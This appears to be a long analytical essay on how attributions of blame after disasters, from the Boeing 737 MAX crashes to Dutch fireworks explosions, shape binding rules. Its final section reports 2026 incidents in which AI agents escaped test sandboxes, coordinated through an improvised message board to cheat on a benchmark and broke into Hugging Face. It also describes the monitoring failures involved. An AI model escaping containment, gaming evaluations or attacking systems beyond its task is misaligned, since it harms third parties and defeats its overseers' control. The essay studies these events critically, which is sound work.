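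Two fireworks explosions in the Netherlands had different outcomes. In 1991 an explosion at a factory in Culemborg killed two people, but officials did not act on the main lessons. After a depot exploded in a residential district of Enschede in 2000, killing 23, the government introduced a much stricter fireworks decree. The second explosion was far deadlier, and the neglect of the first was part of the scandal.

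De Vries's larger claim is hard to prove, though, because a policy window that closes leaves little evidence. Researchers can find the bill or decree that results when a window opens, but nobody keeps a list of the proposals a minister would have considered in a quieter year.

### Conditions that recur

Four conditions appear repeatedly where an event did lead to a rule. They don't all have equally good support.

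Of the conditions that help focusing events lead to new rules, the presence of organised advocates has the most evidence behind it. Birkland found this pattern across different hazards, and the Swiss researchers found it over a long series of floods. In the American states, the side with the stronger organisation and a sympathetic legislature got the laws it wanted. None of these studies assigned advocates at random, so strong groups may have formed where reform was already likely.

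Having a solution already drafted also seems to help. In a 2004 study of aviation security, Birkland argued that Congress could act quickly after September 11, 2001, because people had already debated many of the proposals after the bombing of Pan Am flight 103 in 1988 and the explosion of TWA flight 800 in 1996. The Tylenol seals and the Chernobyl conventions had a similar history. But a rule followed in all of these cases, and a draft probably makes a quick response possible without making it likely. The Bangladesh factory agreement was ready when Tazreen burned, but no further brand signed it until Rana Plaza collapsed five months later.

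Agreement among the parties matters most where one of them can block a law. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, Congress took more than sixteen months to pass a law that even the industry accepted was necessary. A party that controls a state legislature can change gun laws over the other party's objections. The condition is therefore better described as enough agreement to overcome those who can block the rule. This is nearly a truism, but it explains why several states can change their laws after a horrifying event while national law stays the same.

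The evidence that a clear cause leads to new rules is the weakest. People plausibly agree on a remedy sooner when they agree on what went wrong, as with the poisoned capsules. But after a mass shooting, people usually know who fired the gun and still draw opposite lessons. A clear cause seems to help only if it points to one remedy, though researchers have not measured this across many events.

### Fading attention and lapsed rules

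All four conditions must hold long enough for a rule to pass. Reny and colleagues note that news coverage of a shooting usually drops sharply within a few weeks. A legislature may not be in session then. Luca and colleagues looked for effects in the following year because state legislatures often have to wait for their next session. An agency that can issue a rule under existing law, as the FDA did in 1982, has a considerable advantage.

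A rule can also lapse later. Congress banned many semi-automatic assault weapons in 1994, after several notorious shootings, but the law was set to expire after ten years. Congress let it expire in 2004, despite the massacre at Columbine High School in 1999. *Public Mass Shootings*, a statistical study of the years 1966 to 2022, found that the upward trend in such shootings fell substantially while the ban was in force. This suggests that the ban helped but does not prove it, because there was only one national ban and other things changed during those years. The expiry shows that supporters of a rule may have to win support for it again without a fresh event to help them.

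Doubts about an event's cause can give opponents another chance to challenge new rules. In 2013 a fire at a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, set off an explosion that killed 15 people. In response, the Environmental Protection Agency published stricter accident-prevention rules for chemical facilities in January 2017. By then federal investigators had announced that someone had set the fire deliberately. Industry groups cited this when they asked the agency to reconsider, and in 2019 it withdrew most of the new requirements. The agency restored many of them in 2024, then announced in 2025 that it would reconsider those too.

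Changes of president explain these reversals better than the arson finding. But the finding let opponents argue that the rules addressed the wrong problem, even though safer storage could have saved lives no matter who lit the fire. Attributing an event to an outside cause can evidently help those who oppose a rule, as well as those who want to accept one without admitting fault.

### The missing test of an outside cause

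No study described here isolates how an outside cause affects whether binding rules are adopted, and there does not appear to be one elsewhere. The larger studies could not have done so because the type of cause hardly varied within each. Every event in the 85-country study was a natural hazard, and every event in the gun study had a killer whom legislators could blame. Birkland compared natural disasters with industrial accidents, but those differ in many ways besides their cause. Boin and 't Hart describe how politicians blame outside forces, and they propose that researchers study the consequences.

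A proper test would compare many similar events, some attributed to an outsider and others to the government or company itself. It would have to distinguish binding rules from promises and spending, and record whether the government or company supported the rule, opposed it or gave in. It would also have to account for the possibility that an actor may decide to accept a rule first and choose its explanation afterwards. An accident whose official cause changed late, for reasons unrelated to politics, would come closest to an experiment. There are probably too few such accidents for statistical analysis, so the evidence for the mechanism comes mainly from individual negotiations such as the one over Article 3 bis.

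## What happens to the rules when the wrong cause is blamed?

A disaster can lead to a binding rule that does little to reduce the danger. Rule-makers must decide whose behaviour to change, and they usually base that decision on the prevailing account of the cause. If that account is false or omits something important, the rule may bind the wrong people. The crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners are a good example because American officials imposed four sets of requirements between November 2018 and January 2021, each based on a different account of what had gone wrong.

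### A procedure for the pilots

On October 29, 2018, Lion Air flight 610 dived into the Java Sea minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The plane, a Boeing 737 MAX, had a new automatic system called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when it seemed too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. On flight 610 that sensor was wrong by about 20 degrees, so MCAS kept pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manuals.

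The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) knew about the technical fault within days. In its *Emergency Airworthiness Directive* (2018), dated November 7, it warned that a single faulty sensor could cause repeated nose-down commands. But it only required airlines to add a procedure to the flight manual for recognising the problem and switching off the motor that moved the tail. Boeing had issued its own bulletin a day earlier, according to AIN's *Emergency AD Addresses Faulty Sensors in Boeing 737 Max* (2018).

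When Indonesian investigators published their first findings that November, Boeing's statement focused on the airline's repairs and on whether the pilots had used the right switches. Both points had some basis, since Lion Air had kept flying an aircraft with recurring faults, and the crew on the aircraft's previous flight had met the same problem and switched the motor off. But that procedure works only if pilots recognise the fault in time while several alarms are going off. In December an internal FAA analysis estimated that, without a change to MCAS, the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

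### New software and a new law

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on March 10, 2019, killing 157 people. Its pilots switched off the motor that adjusts the tail, as the procedure required, but by then the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't move the tail by hand. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS forced the nose down again. American investigators later complained that the Ethiopian report said too little about the crew, who had left the engines at take-off power. Even so, the crash made it much harder to treat a crew procedure as an adequate remedy.

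China grounded the 737 MAX the next day. The United States followed on March 13, after satellite data showed that the two flights that crashed had followed similar paths. The American grounding lasted twenty months. The FAA ended it with requirements it had proposed in *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), including new flight control software, new display software, wiring changes, a sensor test and revised pilot procedures. The new MCAS compares readings from both sensors, and pilots can overpower it.

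Replacing the software did not address how the old version had passed inspection. The FAA delegates much of the work of certifying Boeing's aircraft to Boeing employees. In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which directed changes to this delegation and a further review of Boeing's part in it (settlement between Boeing and the FAA, 2021). The Act also required manufacturers to disclose more about systems like MCAS. The 2021 settlement resolved two enforcement cases over managers' interference with employees doing the delegated work.

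### Two employees and a compliance programme

Prosecutors gave a narrower account in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021), in which Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides how much training pilots need. The group therefore did not know that MCAS could operate in a wider range of conditions, and it did not require training in a full flight simulator. The prosecutors wrote that the misconduct was not widespread and that senior management had not facilitated it. They also acknowledged that other Boeing employees had told a different part of the FAA about the change to MCAS.

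Boeing agreed to pay a $243.6 million fine, $500 million to the victims' families, and $1.77 billion to airlines, less what it had already paid them. It also had to strengthen its fraud-prevention programme. Prosecutors did not require an outside monitor, partly because they thought few people had been involved.

Prosecutors tried only one of the two technical pilots, Mark Forkner. Koenig reports in *Former Boeing test pilot found not guilty of deceiving FAA* that a jury acquitted him in March 2022 after deliberating for less than two hours. One juror suggested that the problem was more a "corporate and regulatory failure of communication", Flying reported. Richard Reed, a former FAA engineer quoted in AviationPros' *Why Boeing Pilot Forkner was Acquitted in the 737 Max Prosecution*, thought Forkner was not innocent but called him a scapegoat, a small part of a large machine. The acquittal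 did not contradict Boeing's admission, because the jury had to decide whether prosecutors had proved Forkner's own guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

On January 5, 2024, two days before the agreement was due to expire, a panel covering an unused exit blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel for a repair and put it back without the four bolts that should have held it. The missing bolts had nothing to do with MCAS or with what two employees had told the FAA about training.

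Boeing's own assessments between 2021 and 2023 found that doing assembly work out of sequence could lead it to deliver unsafe aircraft, but senior executives prioritized moving aircraft through the factory, according to JD Supra. Manufacturing Dive reported that an expert panel also found a disconnect between employees and senior managers over safety culture, and confusion among employees about the company's safety management system.

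| Date | Account of the cause | What officials required | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | A sensor fault that pilots could handle | A procedure in the flight manual | Software that trusted one sensor |
| November 2020 | Faulty software and weak safeguards around it | New software, sensor tests, wiring changes and procedures | The way the FAA had approved the original design |
| December 2020 | Poor oversight of certification | More disclosure and closer supervision of Boeing's certifiers | Many risks in factory work |
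| January 2021 | Two employees' deception | Better controls against fraud | Pressure to keep production moving |

Each remedy closely matches the institution's account of the cause, but the account did not necessarily produce the remedy. Each institution could have chosen the account that suited its powers. Prosecutors can punish fraud but cannot prosecute a company merely for designing an aircraft badly. The FAA could change a manual immediately, while changing software took time. A broader agreement in 2021 would not necessarily have kept the bolts in place either, since supervising factories was mainly the FAA's job.

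A false account of a disaster can still be followed by the right remedy. Soviet engineers changed the design of Chernobyl-type reactors while their government was still mostly blaming the operators. The wrong remedy is more likely when nobody has a reason to look beyond the official account, or when doing so would be expensive.

### How the Boeing case ended

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's chronology, *United States v. The Boeing Company*, prosecutors decided in May 2024 that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement by failing to run an adequate anti-fraud programme. The company agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea agreement that December. In May 2025 the department signed a non-prosecution agreement instead and asked him to dismiss the charge.

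Under the new deal, Boeing agreed to pay another $243.6 million fine and $444.5 million to the families, and to spend $455 million on compliance, safety and quality, according to Reuters' *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026). The safety and quality spending partly addressed what the first agreement had left out. O'Connor wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public", but dismissed the charge in November 2025 because he thought he had no authority to refuse. An appeals court rejected the families' challenge in March 2026 and declined to rehear it in May. Its ruling became final on June 18.

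The Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) still attributed the crashes to pilots' unfamiliarity with changes to MCAS, although the FAA had refused to let the aircraft fly again without new software. Prosecutors' decision to charge fraud had given even Boeing's critics a reason to emphasise the pilots' training. To qualify as crime victims, the families had to show that Boeing's deception had caused the deaths. Their lawyer, Paul Cassell, explains in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that they argued an honest disclosure would have led to training that prevented both crashes.

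### Why withhold blame?

The main argument for withholding blame is that people report mistakes when it is safe to. American aviation learned this partly from a crash in December 1974, when TWA flight 514 hit a mountain near Washington, killing 92 people. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of landing instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but nobody had a good way to warn those at other airlines.

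The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which could not punish them, took over in 1976 and has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System ever since. Its staff remove names from the reports before sharing them. The FAA normally does not penalise a pilot who breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days. It makes exceptions for crimes, accidents and pilots with a recent violation. NASA has received about two million reports.

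In 2001 Denmark's parliament passed a law that shielded air traffic controllers from punishment when they reported their own errors and kept the reports confidential. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year, according to Peter Nørbjerg's 2003 account. The law also penalised controllers who failed to report, so the protection may not explain the whole increase. More reports do not prove that flying became safer, but they let managers notice a recurring problem before it kills someone.

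The 737 MAX also shows that a confidential reporting system can deliver a warning, but somebody else has to be willing, or obliged, to act on it. In November 2018 an American captain complained to NASA's system that the aircraft's manual was "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient". The model stayed in service, and flight 302 crashed four months later.

### What is lost without blame

Pilots have a reason to be careful even if nobody will punish them, because they are on the aircraft. A manufacturer's executives are not, and they may profit from skipping a precaution. The $243.6 million fine in 2021 equalled Boeing's own estimate of what it had saved by avoiding simulator training. Suppose a company expects prosecutors to discover such a deception half the time. It would save $243.6 million and expect to lose half that in fines, so the deception would be profitable. To cancel the gain,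 the fine would have to be twice as large, at $487.2 million, which was the top of the official range.

The grounding alone cost Boeing many billions of dollars, far more than its fine, but Boeing suffered that loss because two aircraft crashed. If a company thinks a crash is very unlikely, even an enormous potential loss may not deter it from deceiving a regulator, so penalties for the deception itself still matter.

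Blame also matters to victims, because a finding of responsibility can be a form of recognition. In February 2020 the Justice Department told a representative of the flight 302 families that it was not investigating Boeing, which was untrue. The department later apologised for what it called a miscommunication. Paul Njoroge, who lost his wife, three children and mother-in-law in the crash, said there "wouldn't be meaningful accountability without a trial" (Yamat, *Families of plane crash victims ask US appeals court to revive a criminal case*). Not every family agreed, and Boeing's lawyer told the court that more than 60 families supported the 2025 deal.

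The civil cases gave the flight 302 families some of what the criminal case did not. In 2021 Boeing accepted liability for the deaths on that flight and agreed not to blame the pilots or the airline, and in return the families gave up claims for punitive damages. Later trials therefore decided only how much Boeing owed. An Illinois jury awarded $29 million to the family of a United Nations engineer, according to Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*. Although Boeing admitted liability, the agreement meant that its executives did not have to answer questions in open court about how the crash happened.

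### Just culture

Safety specialists have tried to keep the benefits of both approaches through what they call just culture, an idea the psychologist James Reason popularised in the 1990s. Since 2014, European Union law has defined it as a culture in which people are not punished for acts or decisions that fit their training and experience, but may be punished for gross negligence, deliberate violations and destructive acts.

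A mechanic who misreads a badly printed diagram and reports it should not lose his job, but one who signs for an inspection he never did can expect punishment. Cases between these two are harder to judge. If everyone on the night shift skips a check because the schedule leaves no time for it, punishing the one mechanic whose aircraft fails would do little good. Investigators often ask whether a colleague with similar training would have done the same. If so, the problem is probably the schedule and the manager who set it.

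The safety researcher Sidney Dekker objects that "gross negligence" is a judgment somebody makes after the event, and that it matters a great deal who makes it. A company that makes the judgment itself may find its mechanics reckless and its executives merely mistaken, and employees who expect that will stop reporting errors.

Just culture also developed mainly to protect people, such as controllers and mechanics, who make quick decisions under pressure. It is a poor defence for a company that has years to consider a risk and lawyers to advise it. The most defensible arrangement protects employees who report problems but lets regulators and courts punish a company that ignores the reports. Those employees also need some protection from their employer. Reuters reported that in 2025 the FAA again proposed to fine Boeing for interfering with the independence of safety officials.

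### When a false cause can be corrected

A false account can last for years if the organisation that benefits from it also controls the evidence. On April 19, 1989, an explosion in a gun turret on the American battleship *Iowa* killed 47 sailors. The Navy concluded that one of the dead, Clayton Hartwig, had probably caused it on purpose. If a suicidal sailor was to blame, the Navy had no need to change how crews loaded the guns.

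Members of Congress doubted the finding and had Sandia National Laboratories, a government research centre, examine it. Its scientists thought ramming bags of gunpowder into the gun too quickly could ignite them. In May 1990, powder ignited in a Navy test of that theory. The Navy stopped firing the guns and reopened its investigation. In October 1991, it apologised to Hartwig's family and admitted it could not establish the cause.

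The correction depended on outsiders with access to the evidence and no stake in the Navy's account. Japan's parliamentary commission had similar advantages after Fukushima because it could compel people to hand over documents. The flight 007 recordings became available only after the Soviet Union had broken up and Russian leaders had less reason to defend its story. The explanation for the first 737 MAX crash was corrected only after a second crash.

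When the account of what went wrong is corrected, the rule based on it still has to be changed separately. The FAA could replace its 2018 directive because it can revise its own safety requirements. The 2021 agreement was much harder to change. The appeals court held that judges could not rewrite its terms, and prosecutors reopened it only after Boeing broke it. Rules that name no cause, such as the Chernobyl conventions, avoid this problem.

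Bereaved families are now questioning another outside cause in an American court. On December 29, 2024, a Jeju Air Boeing 737-800 hit birds, landed with its wheels up at Muan in South Korea and struck an embankment, killing 179 people. Korean investigators have concentrated on the embankment. According to The Korea Times' *Why Jeju Air crash victims' families are taking Boeing to US courts* (2026), the families of 53 victims are suing Boeing and want its records on how the aircraft's electrical, hydraulic and backup systems should have responded to a bird strike. Their lawyer argues that birds alone cannot explain so many deaths, because manufacturers design aircraft to allow for bird strikes. The records might support him or show that the systems worked as designed. The families are preparing for Boeing to ask the court to send the case to South Korea, where they expect to have much less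 power to obtain those records.

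## Whom did companies and governments blame for the AI agent incidents of 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of another company, Hugging Face. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through many steps, using tools such as a browser or code, with little human direction. OpenAI had not told these agents to attack anyone. As with the 737 MAX, people soon offered several explanations, each suggesting a different remedy.

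### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) says that an autonomous AI system entered part of its infrastructure over a weekend and obtained credentials and some internal data. The company did not yet know whose system it was. It reported the attack to law enforcement, described the weaknesses in its own software that had let the attacker in, and apologised for the disruption.

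On July 21, OpenAI identified itself as the source. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on August 26, explained that the agents had been taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. They were supposed to work in a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from the internet and other systems. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. Agents that were stuck found a way to leave messages for one another, got onto the internet and looked for answers.

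OpenAI asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the agents' behaviour, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that between July 7 and 13, about 1,200 agents used an improvised message board to help one another cheat, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

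The agents already had a way to produce the answers within hours. But they had read about the test online and wrongly believed that its scoring program would reject answers obtained by cheating. In the reasoning they wrote during the task, their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for cheating, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

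### OpenAI's explanation

In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) called the break-in "an unprecedented cyber incident" and described the models as "hyperfocused" on finding a solution. This is close to what Deborah Stone classifies as an accidental story, because people can hardly blame a company for failing to prevent something nobody had seen before. By August OpenAI emphasized the models' own behavior more, writing that their actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Researchers call a model misaligned when it pursues something other than what its developers want.

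OpenAI also conceded in August that the incident "should never have occurred". It had switched off some protections to measure the models' full abilities, and it later found that its normal ChatGPT setup could make them over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. It already had a system for monitoring agents' reasoning but had not run it on these tests. It estimated that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face.

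Training may also have contributed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that during one training run, agents increasingly probed and exploited their surroundings when the proper tools were missing or broken, and that OpenAI's training process sometimes rewarded them for it.

The hardest evidence to reconcile with an unprecedented event is the series of warnings that OpenAI listed in a technical report.

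| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff or monitoring tools noticed | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The significance did not reach the leaders who later handled the July outage |
| June 27 | Suspicious network activity, which staff traced to agents taking ExploitGym | On-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop |
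| July 5 | An outage, and signs that someone had taken control of an internal service | Staff took the service offline, fixed known weaknesses and resumed testing on July 7 |
| July 19 | Unusual use of credentials | Staff investigated, began stopping the tests and contacted Hugging Face |

OpenAI wrote in its August blog post that some of these warnings "should have triggered an earlier response", but in the technical report published the same day it wrote only that they "could have". "Should" suggests that someone failed to do what they ought to have done. The difference may be an accident of drafting, but the blog post's wording would be more useful to a plaintiff.

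According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. That partly excuses them, but it also means the company had no reliable way to tell them. OpenAI acknowledged this when it named weak escalation of early warnings as a contributing cause.

OpenAI's case partly resembles TEPCO's. TEPCO had three years' warning, while OpenAI's staff had seen only some of the behaviour, for less than two months, and the agents used software flaws that were unknown at the time. But OpenAI didn't need to predict those flaws, just as TEPCO didn't need to know the exact height of the wave. OpenAI knew by late June that agents in this test were getting around their restrictions.

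### Anthropic, Meta and Google

Other developers soon disclosed similar incidents. Anthropic announced at the end of July that its Claude models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, Anadolu Agency reported. The International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence* reports that both Anthropic's and Meta's agents had hacked companies after being given internet access by mistake during tests.

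Blaming a misconfigured test is what Stone calls an inadvertent story. The company admits a small human mistake that an engineer can correct by changing a setting. That story doesn't explain why the models attacked real organisations once they could reach them. Anthropic evidently thought the setting wasn't the only problem, because it also built a tool to detect and block attempts to escape from a test.

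Meta pointed to Irregular, an outside company that was testing its model. Blaming a supplier is a familiar defence, and it is more believable here because a similar incident at Google also arose in one of Irregular's tests. But it has the same weakness as the clothing brands' defence in Bangladesh. Although Meta did not run the test, it had chosen the tester and built the model. Meta has said that it is investigating and will publish more.

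| Account of the cause | Who offered it | Nearest of Stone's stories | What it suggests changing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody had seen such an incident before | OpenAI, in July | Accidental | Cyber defences everywhere |
| The models were misaligned | OpenAI, mainly in August | Between mechanical and intentional | Training and monitoring |
| Somebody set up the test wrongly | Anthropic | Inadvertent | Test settings |
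| An outside tester was involved | Meta | Inadvertent, by a supplier | Arrangements with testers |
| The company tested dangerous models carelessly | California | Inadvertent, bordering on intentional | The company's conduct |

The misaligned model is hard to classify. It is not quite a mechanical cause, because nobody at OpenAI had designed an attack on Hugging Face. The agents made plans, divided up the work and discussed whether an action was authorised, as human conspirators might. But most people would hesitate to say that a model intended harm the way a poisoner does, and no court can punish it.

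### Who chose the questions?

METR and Redwood's investigation could not settle which account was right. OpenAI had agreed to an inquiry only into the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration during a single week, so the investigators would naturally find causes in the agents. The inquiry did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the earlier activity in May and June, or the later attack on OpenAI's own systems.

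Commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, a copy of the report on the forum LessWrong, objected to these limits and to OpenAI's power to redact the report. One asked for the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after an air crash. Another defended OpenAI by pointing out that it had twice invited the investigators back when their data proved insufficient.

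The investigators were open about the limits of their investigation and took no payment from OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, far more than outsiders usually see. But OpenAI, its subject, had to agree to the questions, whereas the safety board decides for itself what to investigate.

### California's opposing account

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he rejects the story of "rogue" AI systems as science fiction. He argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and still tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He blames a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety, and accuses the company of misleading the public about how strictly it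 controlled its experiments.

Bonta also claims that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). This weakens the idea of a single freak event, but it is hard to know by how much, because an agent that opens a forbidden web page and one that takes over a server might both count as a loss of control. OpenAI wrote in July that it had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face attack, though its review was still under way.

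The two sides also differ over how OpenAI found out. OpenAI wrote in July that its security team had discovered the activity internally, while Bonta emphasises that the company learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, days late. Both accounts are partly true. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI had already investigated the activity when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials. It then learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and realised that its own agents were behind the attack.

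The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, a legal claim against conduct that interferes with rights a whole community shares. Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the practices he considers unlawful, give up any profits from them, and remove the danger. He also seeks restitution and a penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC.

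If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the penalty would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The total would be far larger if the court counted every misleading statement separately. But the orders are probably the more important remedy, since a judge could enforce them for years. The parties could also agree to such orders in a settlement without admitting fault, and then nobody would decide whether the attack was foreseeable.

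### Does every laboratory have the problem?

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said California's lawsuit seemed to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. He also pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened, and offered to work with the attorney general on "strong, practical safety standards for the entire industry" (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

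Pusateri is right that the problem is common. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had recorded dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. Pusateri's reply is also shrewd, because it combines an industry-wide cause with an industry-wide rule, which would not single OpenAI out.

The reply is a weak defence against negligence, though, because if every laboratory had noticed the problem, OpenAI had more reason to expect it. The company can plausibly argue that the attack was unprecedented in scale, or that misbehaving agents are a familiar difficulty, but the second argument makes the first less useful. Similar failures at competitors do not help its case much either, since a whole industry can be careless.

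The suit may also make companies less open. Before it began, Timothy Laseter, who teaches operations strategy at the University of Virginia, said the worst outcome would be for companies to hide vulnerabilities for fear of being punished for reporting them (Buie-Moltz, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*). Many of the facts most damaging to OpenAI come from its own August report, so another company's lawyers might well advise it to publish less.

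That argument for protecting pilots who report their mistakes applies less well to a company that investigates itself and chooses what to release. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted documents, and a regulator that promised not to punish the company might not have received more. Chris Parker, a colleague of Laseter's, preferred to draw a comparison with product recalls, where companies have reasons to disclose a defect but also face penalties if they fail to act on it.

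### An apology that advertises the product

A company may benefit from describing its product as dangerously powerful. The law professor Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, argued that OpenAI's July statement was both an apology and an advertisement. A careful reader would learn that OpenAI had lowered its own guardrails, but would mostly remember that its models were capable enough to break into a real company by accident. Klonick noted that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public and had enrolled Hugging Face in a programme giving defenders access to its models.

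She borrowed the term "criti-hype" from the historian Lee Vinsel, who used it for criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims about its technology and so helps to promote it. She did not suggest that OpenAI had staged the attack. She objected that the story leads legislators to the wrong remedy. Legislators who think a machine went rogue will want a switch to turn it off, and within days two members of Congress introduced a bill to require one. If they think a company failed to take proper precautions, they will want audits of its testing, duties to report incidents and liability for harm to others.

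The August report came out a month after Klonick wrote, and it supports her on the most important point, because OpenAI admitted that it had not used monitoring it already had. But her claim that the models escaped merely because "someone left the door open" goes too far, because the agents also found and combined several previously unknown software flaws, and hundreds of them coordinated their work.

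The advertisement also probably didn't work on everybody. Jake Williams, a security specialist quoted by Klonick, asked why any business would trust OpenAI with sensitive data again if the cause was a control failure in its testing laboratory. A bank may be impressed by the agents' abilities and still not want them on its network.

### Two studies of blame after AI incidents

Before 2026, companies whose AI systems caused harm usually said very little in public. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) analysed 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies mainly on news stories. They sorted the incidents by who built the system, who used it and who was harmed, then read closely the 48 incidents for which the database's editors had tagged at least one report as a response.

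The editors had tagged 163 reports, but only five were official statements that a developer or user of the system had volunteered. Many of the others recorded what victims, campaigners or legislators had done. Some quoted companies answering a journalist or regulator, and these companies often blamed somebody else. When *Sports Illustrated* was accused of publishing articles by invented authors, its publisher blamed the articles' supplier. The developer of an inaccurate tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, noted that hospitals could adjust it themselves.

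Incidents with an obvious culprit, where one organisation had both built and used the system, were no more likely to draw a response. They made up 45 percent of all incidents but only 33 percent of those with responses. Richards and colleagues also found tentative signs that companies respond more fully when they harm another organisation than when they harm individual users. For example, Microsoft wrote a blog post after its chatbot Tay insulted people, but when the company had harmed an organisation, it launched an inquiry. OpenAI's long report on Hugging Face would fit that pattern.

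These figures describe the database better than AI incidents in general, because the database depends on what journalists, writing almost entirely in English, find interesting and on what a few keen contributors submit. Its editors also only began tagging responses in 2023. Still, the contrast with OpenAI is notable, because Richards and colleagues found that even the five official statements contained almost nothing about what the company had learned or would do differently.

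*Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026), an opinion piece in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, discusses how the public assigns blame. It draws on earlier research and contains no new data. Killoran and Park accept that an AI system cannot bear moral responsibility, and they warn that companies can use "autonomous decision-making" as a defence. But they think that people who blame the machine are often reacting to a real failure, and that investigators should ask what kind of failure it was.

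They distinguish three complaints. People who say they don't know how a system works may have found a lack of transparency. Those who say it overruled them may have found too little human oversight. Those who say it did something no system should ever do are pointing to a broken social or ethical norm. Each complaint should lead investigators back to the people who designed, used or regulated the system.

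This is a sensible way to read public anger, but Killoran and Park did not test whether it leads investigators to the right people. Companies can also describe their systems in whichever way suits them. In the article's main example, families sued the insurer UnitedHealth, alleging that it used an algorithm to deny care. UnitedHealth replied that human reviewers had made every decision, an answer that suits an insurer accused of letting a machine decide. A laboratory accused of careless supervision has reason to emphasize the machine's role instead.

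### When the culprit is the company's own product

Johnson & Johnson could blame the Tylenol poisonings on an outsider, and TEPCO could at first blame the Fukushima accident on the tsunami. OpenAI, by contrast, blamed models that it had built, trained and switched on itself, and the warnings of May and June show that it had some knowledge of how they might behave.

A misaligned model resembles a rogue employee, but removing it gives little assurance about the next model. An employer can dismiss a rogue employee and say that the others are honest, roughly as Exxon did with the captain of the *Exxon Valdez*. OpenAI deactivated the research model that was mainly responsible and restricted access to it, so METR and Redwood could not run experiments on it. But a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for about 5 percent of the activity, and OpenAI traced some of the behaviour to training methods.

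When a company says its product pursued its own course, attacked another company and ignored the limits of its task, it also gives people a reason to demand limits on the product. The more they believe the excuse, the more frightened they are likely to be. Such added pressure is unusual for an excuse, since blaming a criminal or a storm can relieve the pressure to change.

The inequality used earlier, S + P > C + qL, shows the difference. In the first invented example, an actor with no outside cause to blame refused a rule because the benefit and pressure came to 35 and the costs to 40. Suppose blaming its own product reduces the added risk of being held at fault only from 0.20 to 0.18, but public fear raises the pressure from 25 to 35. The benefit and pressure now total 45 and the costs 38, so the actor accepts the rule, mainly because the excuse has made refusal harder.

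A company can still try to direct that pressure at others. OpenAI warned in August that many other models, including open-source ones, would soon have comparable abilities. That is a fair reason for a rule covering every developer, but it also shifts attention from OpenAI's testing to what its competitors may release. A rule covering only released models would not have applied to the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they were still inside OpenAI's laboratory when the attack began.

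## Which constraints followed the 2026 incidents, and do they bind?

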